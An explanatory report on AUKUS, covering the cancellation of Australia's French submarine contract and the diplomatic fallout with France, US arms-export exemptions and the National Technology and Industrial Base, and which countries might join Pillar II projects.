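In April 2016 Australia chose DCNS, a French state-controlled shipbuilder now called Naval Group, over German and Japanese competitors to design twelve submarines to replace its six Collins-class boats. Naval Group was to adapt its new nuclear-powered Barracuda design by replacing the reactor with diesel-electric propulsion, and the submarines would be built in Adelaide.

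The reported cost of Australia's submarine program with France's Naval Group rose from more than A$50 billion in 2016 to about A$80 billion in 2019, according to the Australian National Audit Office. The main partnership agreement took nearly 16 months longer to sign than planned. In September 2018 the defence department refused to begin a design review because Naval Group had left 63 required studies unfinished. That month an expert board advised the government to examine alternatives in case the negotiations failed, and to consider whether the project was worth its risks even if they succeeded.

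By late 2019 the submarine design was nine months behind schedule. The delay was manageable for a project of its size, and the department had not changed the delivery date of the first boat. The Australian National Audit Office's *Project Data Summary Sheet* (2023) shows that the project completed a major design review in September 2021, the month Australia cancelled it. The delays gave the government a reason to look elsewhere, but it also wanted a different kind of submarine.

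### The secret approach to Washington and London

A diesel-electric submarine must regularly come close to the surface to run its engines and recharge its batteries, which makes it easier to detect. A nuclear-powered one can stay deep for months and travel much faster. Scott Morrison, who became prime minister in August 2018, began working on a nuclear "Plan B" in late 2019, according to *Ex-Australia PM feared Macron would 'kill' nuclear sub deal* (Blandy, 2023). In May 2020 he ordered a feasibility study. It concluded that a country without a nuclear industry would need American or British help, according to *New details on how Australia pushed the US for nuclear subs*, in the socialist magazine Solidarity.

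Australian specialists travelled to Washington during 2020, and the head of the Australian navy reportedly raised the idea with his British counterpart early the next year. President Joe Biden was cautious at first. In June 2021 he discussed the plan with Morrison and the British prime minister, Boris Johnson, at a G7 summit in Cornwall. As Morrison left that meeting, President Emmanuel Macron approached him about the French submarines. Over dinner in Paris a few days later, Morrison told Macron he had doubts about the contract but did not mention the alternative.

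Morrison later said that he had only a verbal commitment from the United States and Britain. He feared that France would persuade them to withdraw, which could have left Australia with no new submarines. He wrote to Macron on the eve of the announcement.

*Joint Statement by President Biden, Prime Minister Scott Morrison of Australia* (Biden, Morrison and Johnson, 2021) announced AUKUS on 15 September (16 September in Australia) without mentioning France. The three leaders gave themselves 18 months to work out how to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. They also promised to cooperate on cyber capabilities, AI, quantum technologies and other undersea systems.

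### The 1958 agreement and the choice of reactor

Until AUKUS, the United States had shared its naval reactor technology only with Britain. A 1946 American law had cut off nuclear cooperation even with wartime allies. Congress relaxed it in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik and Britain tested a hydrogen bomb. The amended law let an ally receive the most sensitive information on weapons design only if it had already made "substantial progress" in developing nuclear weapons. Only Britain met that condition, since France did not explode its first bomb until 1960.

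The US–UK Mutual Defence Agreement of July 1958 covered both weapons and submarine propulsion. The United States sold Britain a complete reactor for its first nuclear submarine, HMS Dreadnought, and British engineers built later reactors using American knowledge. In 2024 the two governments removed the expiry date from the parts of the agreement that had required renewal. France received much less help. In 1959 the United States agreed to sell it enriched uranium for a land-based prototype submarine reactor, but the French had to design the reactor themselves.

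The 1958 agreement includes a form of originator control, under which Britain may not pass on American nuclear information or equipment without American authorisation. Canada encountered this rule in the late 1980s when it considered buying British or French nuclear submarines. Britain needed American consent to sell its design, while France did not. Canada abandoned the plan in 1989.

Australia therefore needed Washington's permission even for a British boat. It could have asked France for a nuclear submarine without that permission, and Malcolm Turnbull, Morrison's predecessor, says he arranged the French contract so that Australia could switch to nuclear propulsion after the first few boats without a penalty. *FRIENDS OR ALLIES* (Fowler, 2024) also reports an unsolicited French proposal for eight nuclear submarines at only 10% more than the twelve conventional ones. The price comes from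 Kim Gillis, an Australian who worked for Naval Group, and nobody tested it in a negotiation.

The best technical argument against the French option was the fuel. American and British submarines use weapons-grade uranium, which lasts for the life of the boat. French submarines use low-enriched uranium, similar to the fuel in power stations, and need refuelling about every ten years. A fleet of eight French boats, each serving for 30 years, would need about 16 refuellings. Australia would have had to send the boats to France or build facilities at home to handle reactor fuel. A sealed American or British reactor would avoid this work, although Australia would still depend on foreign suppliers for the reactor.

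The French fuel also had the advantage of needing much more enrichment before anyone could make a bomb from it. AUKUS will give weapons-grade uranium to a country that has promised not to build nuclear weapons, and some arms-control experts worry about the precedent.

The combat system, which combines data from a submarine's sensors and controls its weapons, is a weaker reason for excluding France. Australia wanted an American system, but the French contract already included one. Lockheed Martin's Australian subsidiary was responsible for integrating it, and Australia, France and the United States had special arrangements to protect one another's secrets. The United States would have had to approve the system's use in a nuclear-powered version of the French submarine, but the three countries had already shown that they could fit an American combat system into a French design.

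### The political reasons

Australia wanted a closer military alliance with the United States as well as better submarines. American-designed submarines, or British ones with many of the same parts, would be easier to operate alongside the US Navy and to maintain at shared bases. They would also give the United States a larger stake in Australia's defence. France could not offer Australia a closer alliance with the United States, however good its reactors were.

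France also had its own approach to China. In Sydney in May 2018, Macron proposed a "Paris–Canberra–Delhi axis" and favoured dialogue with China over simple opposition. Fowler argues that the United States wrecked the French contract to stop such a grouping. Australia more likely took the initiative, since Morrison says he approached the Americans himself and Biden apparently needed persuading. American officials may have welcomed the end of French influence without having planned it.

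Britain was useful because it knew the American technology, had experience adapting it to a smaller navy, and had its own submarine industry. It also wanted a larger role in the Indo-Pacific after leaving the EU.

The submarine reactor explains little about why France was left out of the rest of AUKUS. France has strong AI researchers and quantum companies, and work on cyber defence does not require a sealed reactor. The joint statement cites the three countries' "common tradition as maritime democracies", which describes France equally well and so does not explain its exclusion either. The three governments were already used to sharing secrets through the Five Eyes, which France had failed to join on equal terms, so it was easier to begin with three. They also had to keep the submarine plan secret, so they could not consult a fourth government about the other projects.

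### The French complaint and the Australian reply

The French foreign and defence ministers objected to both the cancellation of the submarine contract and France's exclusion from AUKUS in statements on 16 and 17 September 2021 (Le Drian and Parly, 2021, *France recalls ambassadors to US and Australia over submarines*). They said that Australia had violated the letter and spirit of its partnership with France, and that France had nearly two million citizens and more than 7,000 military personnel in the Indo-Pacific. The EU published its own strategy for the region on 16 September.

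France's ambassador to Australia, Jean-Pierre Thebault, later stressed that France had given Australia highly classified data (Cyprus Mail, *French ambassador accuses Australia of deceit over submarine deal*, 2021). He said Australia had ignored "countless opportunities" to consult France (The New Daily, *Scott Morrison’s submarine snub was a ‘stab in the back’*, 2021).

Australia replied that its strategic needs had changed. China's navy had grown quickly since 2016, and relations between Canberra and Beijing had worsened considerably. In its statement, summarised in Security & Defence PLuS's *Prime Minister and Foreign Minister Joint Statement on AUKUS* (2022), the government emphasised the advantages of nuclear over diesel-electric submarines. Labor, then in opposition, accepted the military advice.

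The contract also had exit points and let Australia end the work at any time if it paid compensation. Australia terminated it "for convenience", a legal term meaning that the contractor did not have to be at fault.

Australia has a good answer to French complaints about the cancelled contract, but a weak one to complaints about the deception. France could not reasonably expect Australia to buy submarines it no longer wanted. But Morrison has admitted that he deliberately kept France from finding out for almost two years, while the French continued to share secrets and spend money on the project. He says that not telling Macron was "not the same as lying to him", which concedes most of the French complaint.

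### What the exclusion cost

On 17 September France recalled its ambassadors from Canberra and Washington. It had never recalled its ambassador to the United States before, according to VOA News' *France Recalls US, Australian Ambassadors Over Submarine Deal* (2021). France left its ambassador in London, and Le Drian dismissed Britain as a "fifth wheel". The ambassador to Washington returned about two weeks later, after Biden and Macron spoke, and Thebault went back to Canberra in October. That month Biden called the handling of the announcement clumsy and said he had not known that France had not been informed, according to the radio host in the Australian Minister for Foreign Affairs' *Interview with Jim Wilson, 2GB Drive* (2021).

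The dispute also delayed trade talks between Australia and the EU. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen questioned whether a deal was still possible. The two sides postponed a round planned for 12 October, first by a month (Packham, 2021) and then until February 2022 (Malay Mail, 2021). An EU official told BreakingNews.ie that the submarines had played a part but that a deal had not been ready anyway (*EU-Australia trade talks postponed after submarine deal dispute*). The round began on 7 February (EEAS, *Report of the 12th round of negotiations for a trade agreement*, 2022), so the direct delay was less than four months.

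The talks later broke down for other reasons. B360's *EU, Australia sign free trade pact, announce new defence partnership* (2026) attributes the breakdown to Australian demands to sell more red meat and a dispute over product names such as prosecco. The two sides concluded negotiations on 24 March 2026, according to EEAS's *EU and Australia strengthen relations with Security and Defence Partnership* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU and Australia deepen security ties amid trade pact completion* (2026) reports that they had still not signed the agreement in September. The Australian parliament looks likely to ratify it in 2027 with support from the Greens, according to Beef Central's *Greens back Australia-EU Free Trade Agreement's ratification* (2026).

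In June 2022 Australia's new Labor government agreed to pay Naval Group €555 million, or about A$830 million, in a settlement that Albanese called fair and equitable in *Naval Group Settlement*. By the end of that month, Australia had spent about A$3.1 billion on the cancelled project, including the settlement. That total is about 1% of the A$268–368 billion that the government estimated in 2023 the AUKUS submarines would cost over three decades. Some of the work on the cancelled project helped with plans to keep the Collins boats in service. Naval Group recovered commercially, and in 2024 the Netherlands chose it to build four conventional submarines from the same Barracuda family.

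France and Australia resumed defence cooperation fairly quickly. In 2023 they agreed to jointly make artillery shells for Ukraine and to give each other's forces more access to military facilities. SBS reported that Thebault, the French ambassador, was still calling the submarine affair "treason" as he prepared to leave his post that year. In July 2026 Australian defence officials assured French companies of future work, including in shipbuilding. The title of Intelligence Online's *Cinq ans après AUKUS, Canberra tend une main timide* (2026) ("Five years after AUKUS, Canberra extends a timid hand") suggests that this was a modest opening.

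French cooperation with Britain has gone much further. In July 2025 the two countries agreed to coordinate their nuclear arsenals more closely. British jets joined a French nuclear exercise for the first time in October 2026, according to CNA's *British jets join French nuclear exercise for first time, France says* (2026). An analyst quoted in Ruitenberg's *France, UK carry out joint airborne nuclear-strike exercise for first time* (2026) called the joint exercise a revolution for a French force that had always operated alone.

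These agreements show that exclusion from AUKUS did not permanently damage France's willingness to work with its members. But France and Britain were responding to growing threats in Europe and doubts about American support, so their relationship might have recovered more slowly in calmer times. A lasting loss of trust is also hard for outsiders to detect, because France may share fewer sensitive designs with Australia or demand larger cancellation payments without saying why.

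### Could France have had notice or a smaller role?

Telling France in 2020 would have been risky for Australia. The Americans had not agreed to help, and Naval Group might have slowed its work or hardened its terms once it knew Australia was looking elsewhere. Australia could have asked France for a nuclear option without revealing the American one, since the contract already allowed for a switch. That would have given Australia a price to compare and made the French complaint much weaker.

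Earlier notice became more practical after the summit in June 2021. The three governments could have put their commitments in writing and then told Macron a few weeks before the announcement. France would probably have lobbied hard in Washington, and Biden might have hesitated. But if a few weeks of French objections would have changed his mind, he should arguably have heard them before he decided. France would have been angry about losing the contract in any case, though probably less so without the deception.

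A French role in the submarine project itself was unrealistic. The United States would have had to share reactor secrets with another country, and France's different fuel and reactor designs would have added little. Australia could have kept an order for a few conventional French boats to use until the nuclear ones arrived, but its small navy would then have had to train crews and stock parts for several types of submarine.

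France could more easily have joined the work on AI, quantum technologies or undersea sensors. The three governments could have invited it to individual projects without sharing reactor information, as they later considered doing with other countries. American arms-export rules would have slowed the sharing of military technology, but they posed a similar problem for Britain and Australia in 2021. France might have refused an invitation, which would not have replaced a contract worth tens of billions, but offering one would have required little of the three governments.

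## Trusted partners in US law: the National Technology and Industrial Base and arms-export exemptions

When AUKUS began in 2021, American companies still needed a licence to send most military technology to Britain or Australia, even though American law had counted both countries' defence industries as part of the US industrial base since 2016. Congress ordered a broad exemption from arms-export licensing for the two allies in December 2023, and companies could begin using it in September 2024.

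### The National Technology and Industrial Base

The US Code defines the National Technology and Industrial Base (NTIB) as people and organisations "engaged in research, development, production, integration, services, or information technology activities conducted within" five countries: Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. The definition depends on where the work takes place, not on who owns the company. Read literally, it covers the Australian factories of Thales, a French company, but not a British company's factory in Germany.

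The five NTIB countries are also the members of the Five Eyes, but Congress took 30 years to name them all. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) traces the NTIB to the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1993, when Canada was the only foreign country included. Congress wanted to formalise the already close relationship between the American and Canadian defence industries. It added Britain and Australia in December 2016, in the act for fiscal year 2017, and New Zealand in December 2022, in the act for fiscal year 2023.

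By 2016 Congress was worried about losing access to new technology. The US share of global research and development spending fell from about 69% in 1960 to about 30% in 2022, because other countries' spending grew faster. A Senate committee also feared that companies and universities were moving research abroad to avoid American export controls.

NTIB status mainly helps companies sell to the Pentagon. The Pentagon can restrict purchases of conventional ammunition to NTIB suppliers. It must also buy buses, some parts for naval vessels and certain satellite navigation devices from NTIB manufacturers, unless the secretary of defence waives the rule. Some companies with owners in NTIB countries can win contracts for secret programmes without the finding of national interest that other foreign-owned companies need.

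NTIB status does not exempt anyone from export licensing or give the four allies a vote. Only American officials sit on the council that coordinates the NTIB, and the five governments have no public joint body to run it. Other American laws still favour domestic suppliers, for example by reserving some contracts for small US businesses. The 2017 act called for "seamless integration" of the five industrial bases, but analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service think the results have fallen well short.

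### Earlier exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia

The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the US rules on exports of defence articles and know-how. Canada has long had an exemption for many unclassified items.

In 1999 the State Department sharply narrowed that exemption after American investigators found that military goods had passed through Canada to countries such as Iran and China. It restored much of the exemption in 2001, once Canada had tightened its own controls.

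Britain and Australia wanted similar treatment, and in 2007 each signed a defence trade treaty with the United States. The treaties took effect in 2012 and 2013, but few companies used them because they covered a limited range of work and came with awkward conditions.

### The test of comparable controls

The defence authorisation act for 2024 gave the State Department 120 days to decide whether Britain and Australia each had export controls comparable to American ones, and a comparable exemption from those controls for the United States. Under an older provision of US arms-export law, a comparable system should include a list of controlled items, binding promises from buyers about use and resale, a watch list of suspect companies, and American approval before US-made items went to a third country.

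In April 2024 the State Department reported to Congress but did not certify Australia or Britain, according to Harris (2024), in *When will AUKUS allies receive US export control exemptions?* Australia had just passed its Defence Trade Controls Amendment Act. The act made it an offence to pass controlled technology to many foreign citizens inside Australia without a permit, or to send certain Australian goods and technology from one foreign country to another, but it exempted most transfers to Britain and the United States. Britain pointed to its National Security Act 2023, which strengthened the penalties for passing protected information to foreign powers, and issued a general licence for exports to its two partners.

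The State Department certified Britain and Australia on 15 August 2024 (Sidley, 2024). According to Crowell & Moring's *DDTC Publishes ITAR Amendments to Implement the AUKUS Exemption*, the British and Australian changes together met the conditions. The exemption took effect on 1 September. The Commerce Department had already loosened its separate controls on less sensitive military goods and dual-use items for both countries in April.

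Congress named Australia and Britain as the only candidates for the AUKUS arms-export exemption before it set the test they had to meet. Japan could not qualify even if it copied every line of the Australian law. But any country can apply for the exemption that BIS created in September 2024 for quantum computers and chipmaking equipment by adopting matching controls.

The new exemption for Britain and Australia excludes even Canada. When the State Department invited public comments, one commenter asked it to include Canada or to rewrite the older Canadian exemption in the same terms. The department replied that Congress had created the two exemptions under different legal powers. Canada is now worse off than Britain and Australia in one respect, because its exemption covers only unclassified items and theirs can cover classified ones.

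### One transfer before and after the rule

Suppose an American company wants to send an engineering firm in Adelaide unclassified drawings of the steering system for an uncrewed military boat. The Adelaide firm will improve the design with a partner in Bristol.

Before September 2024, the American company would normally have asked the State Department to approve a technical assistance agreement naming both partners and describing the work. If the Adelaide firm later wanted to bring in a second British company, the American company would have had to amend the agreement and wait for approval again.

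Now the three companies can exchange the drawings without a licence if they meet these conditions:

1. The American company has registered with the State Department and is eligible to export.
2. The Adelaide and Bristol firms are authorised users, meaning that their own governments and the United States have vetted them and they have accepted American terms.
3. The drawings stay within the three countries.
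4. The technology is not on the Excluded Technology List.
5. The transfer is below the value at which the State Department must notify Congress, and does not involve making certain major military equipment abroad.

The companies can add a second British company without new American approval if it is already an authorised user. Otherwise, they need a licence or another exemption.

If the Adelaide firm wants to sell finished boats to Japan, it must still ask Washington for permission, because the boats were built with American know-how. Several commenters had argued that a licence from Canberra should be enough, since the exemption already depended on Australia having controls comparable to American ones. The US State Department rejected this in *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2024), the interim rule that created the exemption. It said comparable controls help to stop illicit transfers,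 but a decision to export arms also involves each country's own foreign policy. This is originator control applied to weapons, since the United States still decides who else gets its technology even when it trusts Australia to guard it.

### What the exemption leaves out

The law requires some of the exclusions, including those for many missile technologies. The State Department added others after consulting the Pentagon. The list of exclusions covers parts for the F-22 fighter, classified encryption devices, some naval sonar, nuclear weapons technology, and some manufacturing know-how for jet engines and hypersonic weapons. It also includes some classified parts of the engine for the F-35 fighter, which Britain and Australia fly.

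The list also includes much of the know-how for building submarines, even though submarines are the main purpose of AUKUS. One commenter estimated that companies would need about 200 manufacturing agreements to transfer the relevant skills. The State Department answered that naval reactors already require a separate agreement under nuclear law, and that it would decide other submarine applications quickly. The exemption therefore helps ordinary military trade more than the submarine project that led Congress to pass it.

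The department shortened the list before the exemption began. It had first proposed to exclude certain source code (the human-readable instructions of a computer program) and some classified know-how for electronic warfare. It dropped both exclusions after companies explained that joint development would be difficult without sharing the code and know-how.

For exports the exemption does not cover, the 2024 act set targets for deciding license applications faster: 30 days for work under agreements between governments and 45 days for everything else. The targets also apply to Canada.

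The US State Department's final rule of 30 December 2025 (*International Traffic in Arms Regulations*, 2025) extended the exemption to some work outside the three countries. A contractor supporting Australian troops overseas can now receive spare parts that the United States had already licensed for export, without a second licence. The rule also confirmed that national government departments in Britain and Australia can use the exemption without appearing on the list of authorised users.

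### How much trade it covers

When the exemption was announced, the Australian government estimated that more than 70% of American defence exports to Australia under ITAR would no longer need a licence. It also expected the reforms to remove the need for about 900 Australian permits a year for exports to Britain and the United States.

The State Department later checked three months of licence requests for Britain and Australia against the Excluded Technology List. About 18% involved something on the list, and the department decided those requests in 16.6 days on average. The rest did not necessarily qualify for the exemption, since a request could still be ineligible because of its value or because one of the companies was not an authorised user.

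By the end of 2025 more than 700 British and Australian organisations had become authorised users, which allows them to receive exports under the exemption, but this figure doesn't measure how often they do. Some companies complained that enrolment was slow and that the three governments ran it differently. The department had also been speeding up every licence application for the two countries, which gave companies less reason to switch to the exemption. It now speeds up applications only for exports that no exemption covers, so a company that could use the exemption but prefers a licence may have to wait longer.

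The exemption appears to improve on the 2007 treaties, although a count of transfers or a fall in licence applications would be better evidence. A month after it took effect, two senior House Republicans warned that the remaining restrictions could hinder competition with China (Robertson, 2024, *House leaders urge White House to share more tech with Australia, UK*).

### Two other lists with the same names

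The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which the Treasury chairs, reviews foreign investments for risks to national security. It exempts some property purchases and some non-controlling investments by qualifying investors from "excepted foreign states" such as Britain. It can still review a British company's takeover of an American one. Each investor must qualify individually, and at least three-quarters of a company's board members must be citizens of the United States or an excepted state.

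CFIUS named Australia, Britain and Canada as eligible foreign states in 2020. US Treasury's *How did Treasury determine the eligible foreign states under the regulations?* cites intelligence sharing and the integration of defence industries as the reasons. New Zealand followed in January 2022, partly because of its intelligence relationship with the United States. Membership of older groups therefore helped these countries join a new one, even though screening foreign investment has little to do with intercepting signals.

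Each country also had to show that it properly screened foreign investment at home. Akin Gump's *CFIUS Formally Determines United Kingdom and New Zealand Will Remain Foreign Excepted* explains that Australia and Canada passed in January 2022, when Britain had only just begun to use its new screening powers. US Treasury's *Treasury Takes Action Related to Excepted Foreign State* (2023) reports that Britain and New Zealand passed too. This was a real test, but it does not explain why the list has only four countries, since France, Germany and Japan also screen foreign investment.

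The Technical Cooperation Program is older than any of these arrangements. It grew out of a meeting in October 1957 between President Dwight Eisenhower and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, shortly after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. Canada joined almost at once, Australia in 1965 and New Zealand in 1969. Defence scientists from the five countries exchange research, compare test results and divide up work to avoid duplicating experiments. Each government pays for its own part, and the programme does not replace export licences.

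| Arrangement | Canada | Britain | Australia | New Zealand | Who can add a country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Technical Cooperation Program | 1957 | 1957 | 1965 | 1969 | Its members |
| National Technology and Industrial Base | Fiscal 1993 act | Fiscal 2017 act | Fiscal 2017 act | Fiscal 2023 act | US Congress |
| Foreign-investment exceptions | 2020 | 2020 | 2020 | 2022 | CFIUS |
| AUKUS exemption from ITAR | No, has an older one | 2024 | 2024 | No | US Congress |

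### Predictable trust or old choices

A company deciding whether to build an ammunition plant in Australia needs to know that the plant will still count as a trusted source in ten years. A statutory list gives some assurance, because a president cannot remove Australia from the NTIB without Congress. By contrast, BIS moved the United Arab Emirates into its upper tier of export destinations by regulation in 2026, and could remove it the same way.

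But the statute protects a country's membership in the NTIB more than the benefits of membership. The State Department can exclude more technologies from the AUKUS exemption by changing its regulations, and in 1999 it cut back Canada's exemption while Canada stayed in the NTIB. Canada also remained in the NTIB when the Pentagon restricted military contacts with the country in November 2026.

The lists preserve old choices. All four foreign countries on them were in the group that Britain and the United States formed through the Commonwealth clauses of the UKUSA agreement. Twenty countries operate the F-35, according to the Congressional Research Service, and New Zealand is the only NTIB country that does not. If Congress had drawn up a new list in 2022 of countries that could make weapons in quantity, it would hardly have chosen New Zealand before Japan or South Korea. New Zealand's advantage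 was that American officials had already shared secrets with it for decades.

Officials can judge a country's security better by working with it for 60 years than by reading its laws. But a country outside the lists gets fewer chances to build such a record of cooperation.

### The case for Japan, South Korea and others

South Korea and Japan are the largest shipbuilders after China, and South Korea makes artillery shells and armoured vehicles in large numbers. Japan already helps produce American-designed missile interceptors. Adding both to the NTIB would give the Pentagon more suppliers in a long war. The Atlantic Council's *Leveraging the National Technology Industrial Base to Address Great-Power Competition* also argues that the NTIB needs a different form now that companies outside the defence industry, many of them abroad, lead in new technology. The Congressional Research Service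 mentions Germany, Israel, South Korea and Switzerland as highly innovative economies outside the NTIB. In the defence authorisation act for 2026, Congress told the Pentagon to study whether to add Israel.

The research service also gives the main objections to expansion. More members would make joint policies harder to coordinate and could bring unforeseen security risks, and the existing members may need to agree. They have a commercial reason to hesitate, because Canadian and Australian ammunition makers would face new competitors for protected Pentagon contracts. American arms companies might object too, since South Korean tanks and howitzers already compete with theirs abroad. Japan's clearance system for company employees dates only from 2025, so it has a short track record.

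The Trump administration is considering a narrower way to help such countries. In November 2026 the State Department announced plans for an ITAR general licence that would approve some transfers to trusted partners in advance. The announcement named no eligible governments or equipment, according to IANS's *US plans faster arms-export approvals, new license route for trusted partners* (2026). According to Brunnstrom's *US hopes to move soon on defense licensing mechanism for partners* (2026), Fleet White, a senior State Department official, said on 3 December that the licence could cover lower-risk items for close partners, including South Korea. White hoped to move ahead within about a month and said the British and Australian exemption had begun with something similar.

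A general licence would be easier to grant and withdraw than a place in a statute. It would also solve a different problem from NTIB membership. It would let an American company send approved parts to a South Korean shipyard without waiting for permission, but it would give the shipyard no new right to sell to the Pentagon. South Korea has sought better access through a separate procurement agreement, but Brunnstrom reports that those talks, which began in 2024, are on pause.

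## AUKUS Pillar II and its waiting candidates

Pillar II of AUKUS covers advanced military technologies other than nuclear-powered submarines, and it is the only part that other countries can hope to join. In 2024 Australia, Britain and the United States named Japan, Canada, New Zealand and South Korea as possible partners. Japan took part in a test at sea the following year. But in May 2026 the three founders announced their first large project under Pillar II, which was only for their own countries.

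### What Pillar II covers

In a report for the US Congress, *AUKUS Pillar 2 (Advanced Capabilities)*, Nicastro (2024) counted at least eight working groups. Six deal with particular technologies, and the other two with innovation and information sharing. The table gives one example of the published work in each technology, mostly from Nicastro and the Australian Department of Defence's *Capability achievements*.

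| Technology | Example of the work |
|---|---|
| Undersea warfare | Launching and recovering underwater drones through submarines' torpedo tubes |
| AI and autonomy | Software that helps patrol aircraft to find submarines |
| Quantum | A comparison of atomic clocks, for navigation without GPS |
| Hypersonics | A first joint test flight in July 2025, with more planned from 2026 to 2028 |
| Electronic warfare | A competition that led to contracts worth over A$8 million for two Australian companies |
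| Advanced cyber | Tools to protect companies that supply the three navies |

The AI work is practical and fairly narrow. Patrol aircraft drop sonobuoys, floating sensors that listen for submarines, and shared AI software helps crews sort through data from all three countries' buoys. The founders said in December 2023 that they had demonstrated the software and would deploy it. It first flew on an Australian aircraft during an exercise in July 2025. In the same exercise, the three militaries used AI on air, land and sea drones to detect and delay a simulated landing on the Australian coast. The department's list of results includes no joint work on large general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots.

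Nicastro describes no voting rule and notes that each working group may operate differently. The three governments seem to choose projects by agreement. In the Australian Department of Defence's *Opening remarks AUKUS Defence Ministers' Meeting, Singapore* (2026), Hegseth thanked his two counterparts for finding a project critical to all three countries.

Each government then pays for its own share. David Nockels, who runs Australia's part of Pillar II, said in the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS (Advanced Capabilities) Webinar* (2026) that Australia's share comes from its ordinary defence investment programme. He thought it unlikely that any contract would be for a Pillar II project alone. A government that dislikes a project can therefore decline to fund it. The founders do not all contribute to every activity. In the quantum trial, Australia and the United States each supplied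 four of the eight clocks, and Britain supplied none.

### The factors for choosing partners

The three defence ministers explained how they would choose partners on 8 April 2024, in the U.S. Department of Defense's *AUKUS Defense Ministers Joint Statement* (2024). They promised to take into account "factors such as":

- technological innovation;
- financing;
- industrial strengths;
- the ability to protect sensitive data and information;
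- the effect on peace and stability in the Indo-Pacific.

A week later Britain's defence secretary told Parliament that the founders had made enough progress among themselves to begin consulting other countries, but that the submarine project would stay closed to them (Parallel Parliament, *Monday 15th April 2024*, 2024).

The ministers set no minimum for any factor and did not rank them, so a candidate cannot know whether a large defence industry would make up for weak secrecy laws. The factor on regional peace leaves the most room for judgement. The founders argue that AUKUS promotes peace by deterring aggression, while a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson quoted by The Washington Times (2024) said it fuelled military confrontation. Because the founders pay for projects from their national budgets, "financing" probably means that a partner should be able to fund its own work, not that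 it must pay into a common budget.

The founders also justified their interest in Japan partly by its close defence ties with each of them, a factor that was not on the published list. In *Joint Statement by President Biden, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese of Australia*, Biden, Albanese and Starmer (2024) gave the same reason that September for consulting Canada, New Zealand and South Korea. The leaders did not name France, although it would do well on most of the published factors. Its relations with Australia had only recently begun to recover from the cancelled submarine contract. They did not name Taiwan either, although Broinowski reports in *AUKUS Pillar 2*, a briefing for Australia's parliament, that it had expressed interest.

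### Joining a project instead of the group

The ministers offered outsiders a part in "individual Pillar II projects" rather than membership of AUKUS. They said they had developed principles and models for this but did not describe them in the statement.

Suppose Japan joined a project on the sound signals that navies use to communicate with underwater drones. Japanese engineers would have to learn the other countries' signal formats and share their own. They would not need to see the drones' weapons or any results from the hypersonic flights, so a leak in Tokyo would put only the communication project at risk. Japan would also have no say over which country joined next. The signals intelligence coalition in Afghanistan gave third parties access in a similar way.

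This arrangement suits the founders better than the partner. A Japanese company might hesitate to build a production line for drone parts if its government could lose access when the project ended. A partner would also have to negotiate entry into each new project. The exemption from American arms-export licensing covers only Britain and Australia, so American companies would often need a licence to send a Japanese partner technology that they could send a British one without a licence.

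### Japan

Japan was the founders' first choice. Fumio Kishida, then prime minister, responded warmly to the ministers' statement in April 2024. The next month four US senators from both parties introduced a bill telling the administration to discuss Pillar II with Tokyo. The United States Studies Centre's *Most Australians agree with expanding AUKUS to include Japan* reports that 54% of people polled in Australia in 2023 favoured adding Japan.

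Japan's navy has advanced underwater and uncrewed systems, including vessels that gather information and clear mines, and it was already researching undersea warfare with Australia. Pacific Forum's *Optimal Partner* argues that Japan has a larger market and a more advanced economy than Canada or New Zealand, and that South Korea is too preoccupied with North Korea to concentrate on China. The objection to South Korea matters less for a technology project than for a military alliance, because a sensor that can find a North Korean submarine can also help find a Chinese one.

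The main obstacle was the protection of secrets. Broinowski wrote in August 2024 that Japan and South Korea would need stringent laws on sensitive information before their participation was confirmed. Japan's new clearance system for company employees has since removed part of this obstacle. Broinowski also expected Japan's constitution and budget to limit what it could do.

In September 2024 the leaders of the three founding countries said they were exploring with Japan how to make their maritime drones work together, as "an initial area of cooperation". The first published result came ten months later at the Talisman Sabre exercise in Australia, where the four countries used sound signals to give a large underwater drone new tasks without bringing it to the surface. Radio waves travel poorly through seawater, so a drone that depends on radio has to surface for its orders and risks being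 seen. Allies that want to direct one another's drones underwater need compatible sound signals.

Japan took an active part in the test, and the Australian defence department describes the four countries as working together to improve the technique. But the department mentions no agreement, budget or continuing role for Japan, and its accounts of a larger exercise in late 2025 and of trials off Hawaii in July 2026 name only the AUKUS partners. The Diplomat (2025) called Japan a "quasi-member", which seems too strong for a country whose only published role was in one test. Japan may be doing more in secret, since much of Pillar II is classified.

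Japan has a much larger role in the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP), through which it is developing a fighter with Britain and Italy. It needs the aircraft to replace its ageing F-2s. As a founder of GCAP, Japan can work with Britain on advanced military technology whatever happens in AUKUS.

### Canada

Justin Trudeau, Canada's prime minister in 2024, said he had held "excellent conversations" with the AUKUS leaders about joining Pillar II, according to the Lowy Institute's *AUKUS Pillar II growing too quickly*. Canada already belongs to the Five Eyes and to The Technical Cooperation Program, from which Broinowski says Pillar II originated, so protecting secrets should be less of an obstacle for Canada than for Japan.

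Canada's potential contribution is less obvious. The Asia Society Policy Institute's *Expand AUKUS Pillar Two*, a recommendation to the Trump administration, cites Japan's advanced manufacturing and South Korea's strengths in hypersonics and shipbuilding. For Canada and New Zealand, it cites only their Five Eyes membership. This undersells Canada, which has strong researchers in AI and quantum computing, but the founders have them too.

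Canada's relations with Washington are now a bigger obstacle. Hegseth restricted military contacts in November 2026, so this is a poor time for Canada to ask the Pentagon for a place in a new weapons project.

In July 2026 Canada decided to take a role in GCAP (Ryall, 2026, *Why Japan’s fighter jet future looks ‘more optimistic’ with Canada’s entry*). Germany was reportedly exploring whether it could join too. Analysts connected these moves to a growing belief among American allies that the Trump administration was unreliable. GCAP's founders also had a practical reason to welcome others. Tokyo was frustrated with Britain because its shortage of defence funds threatened to delay the fighter by several years, and Canada's entry eased Japanese fears about the programme.

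### New Zealand

New Zealand's possible place in a second tier of AUKUS came up as early as 2021. In August 2024 Prime Minister Christopher Luxon said his country "could potentially partner in Pillar II". New Zealand's nuclear-free law does not prevent it from joining, because Pillar II does not involve nuclear propulsion. But many New Zealanders may still associate AUKUS mainly with nuclear submarines.

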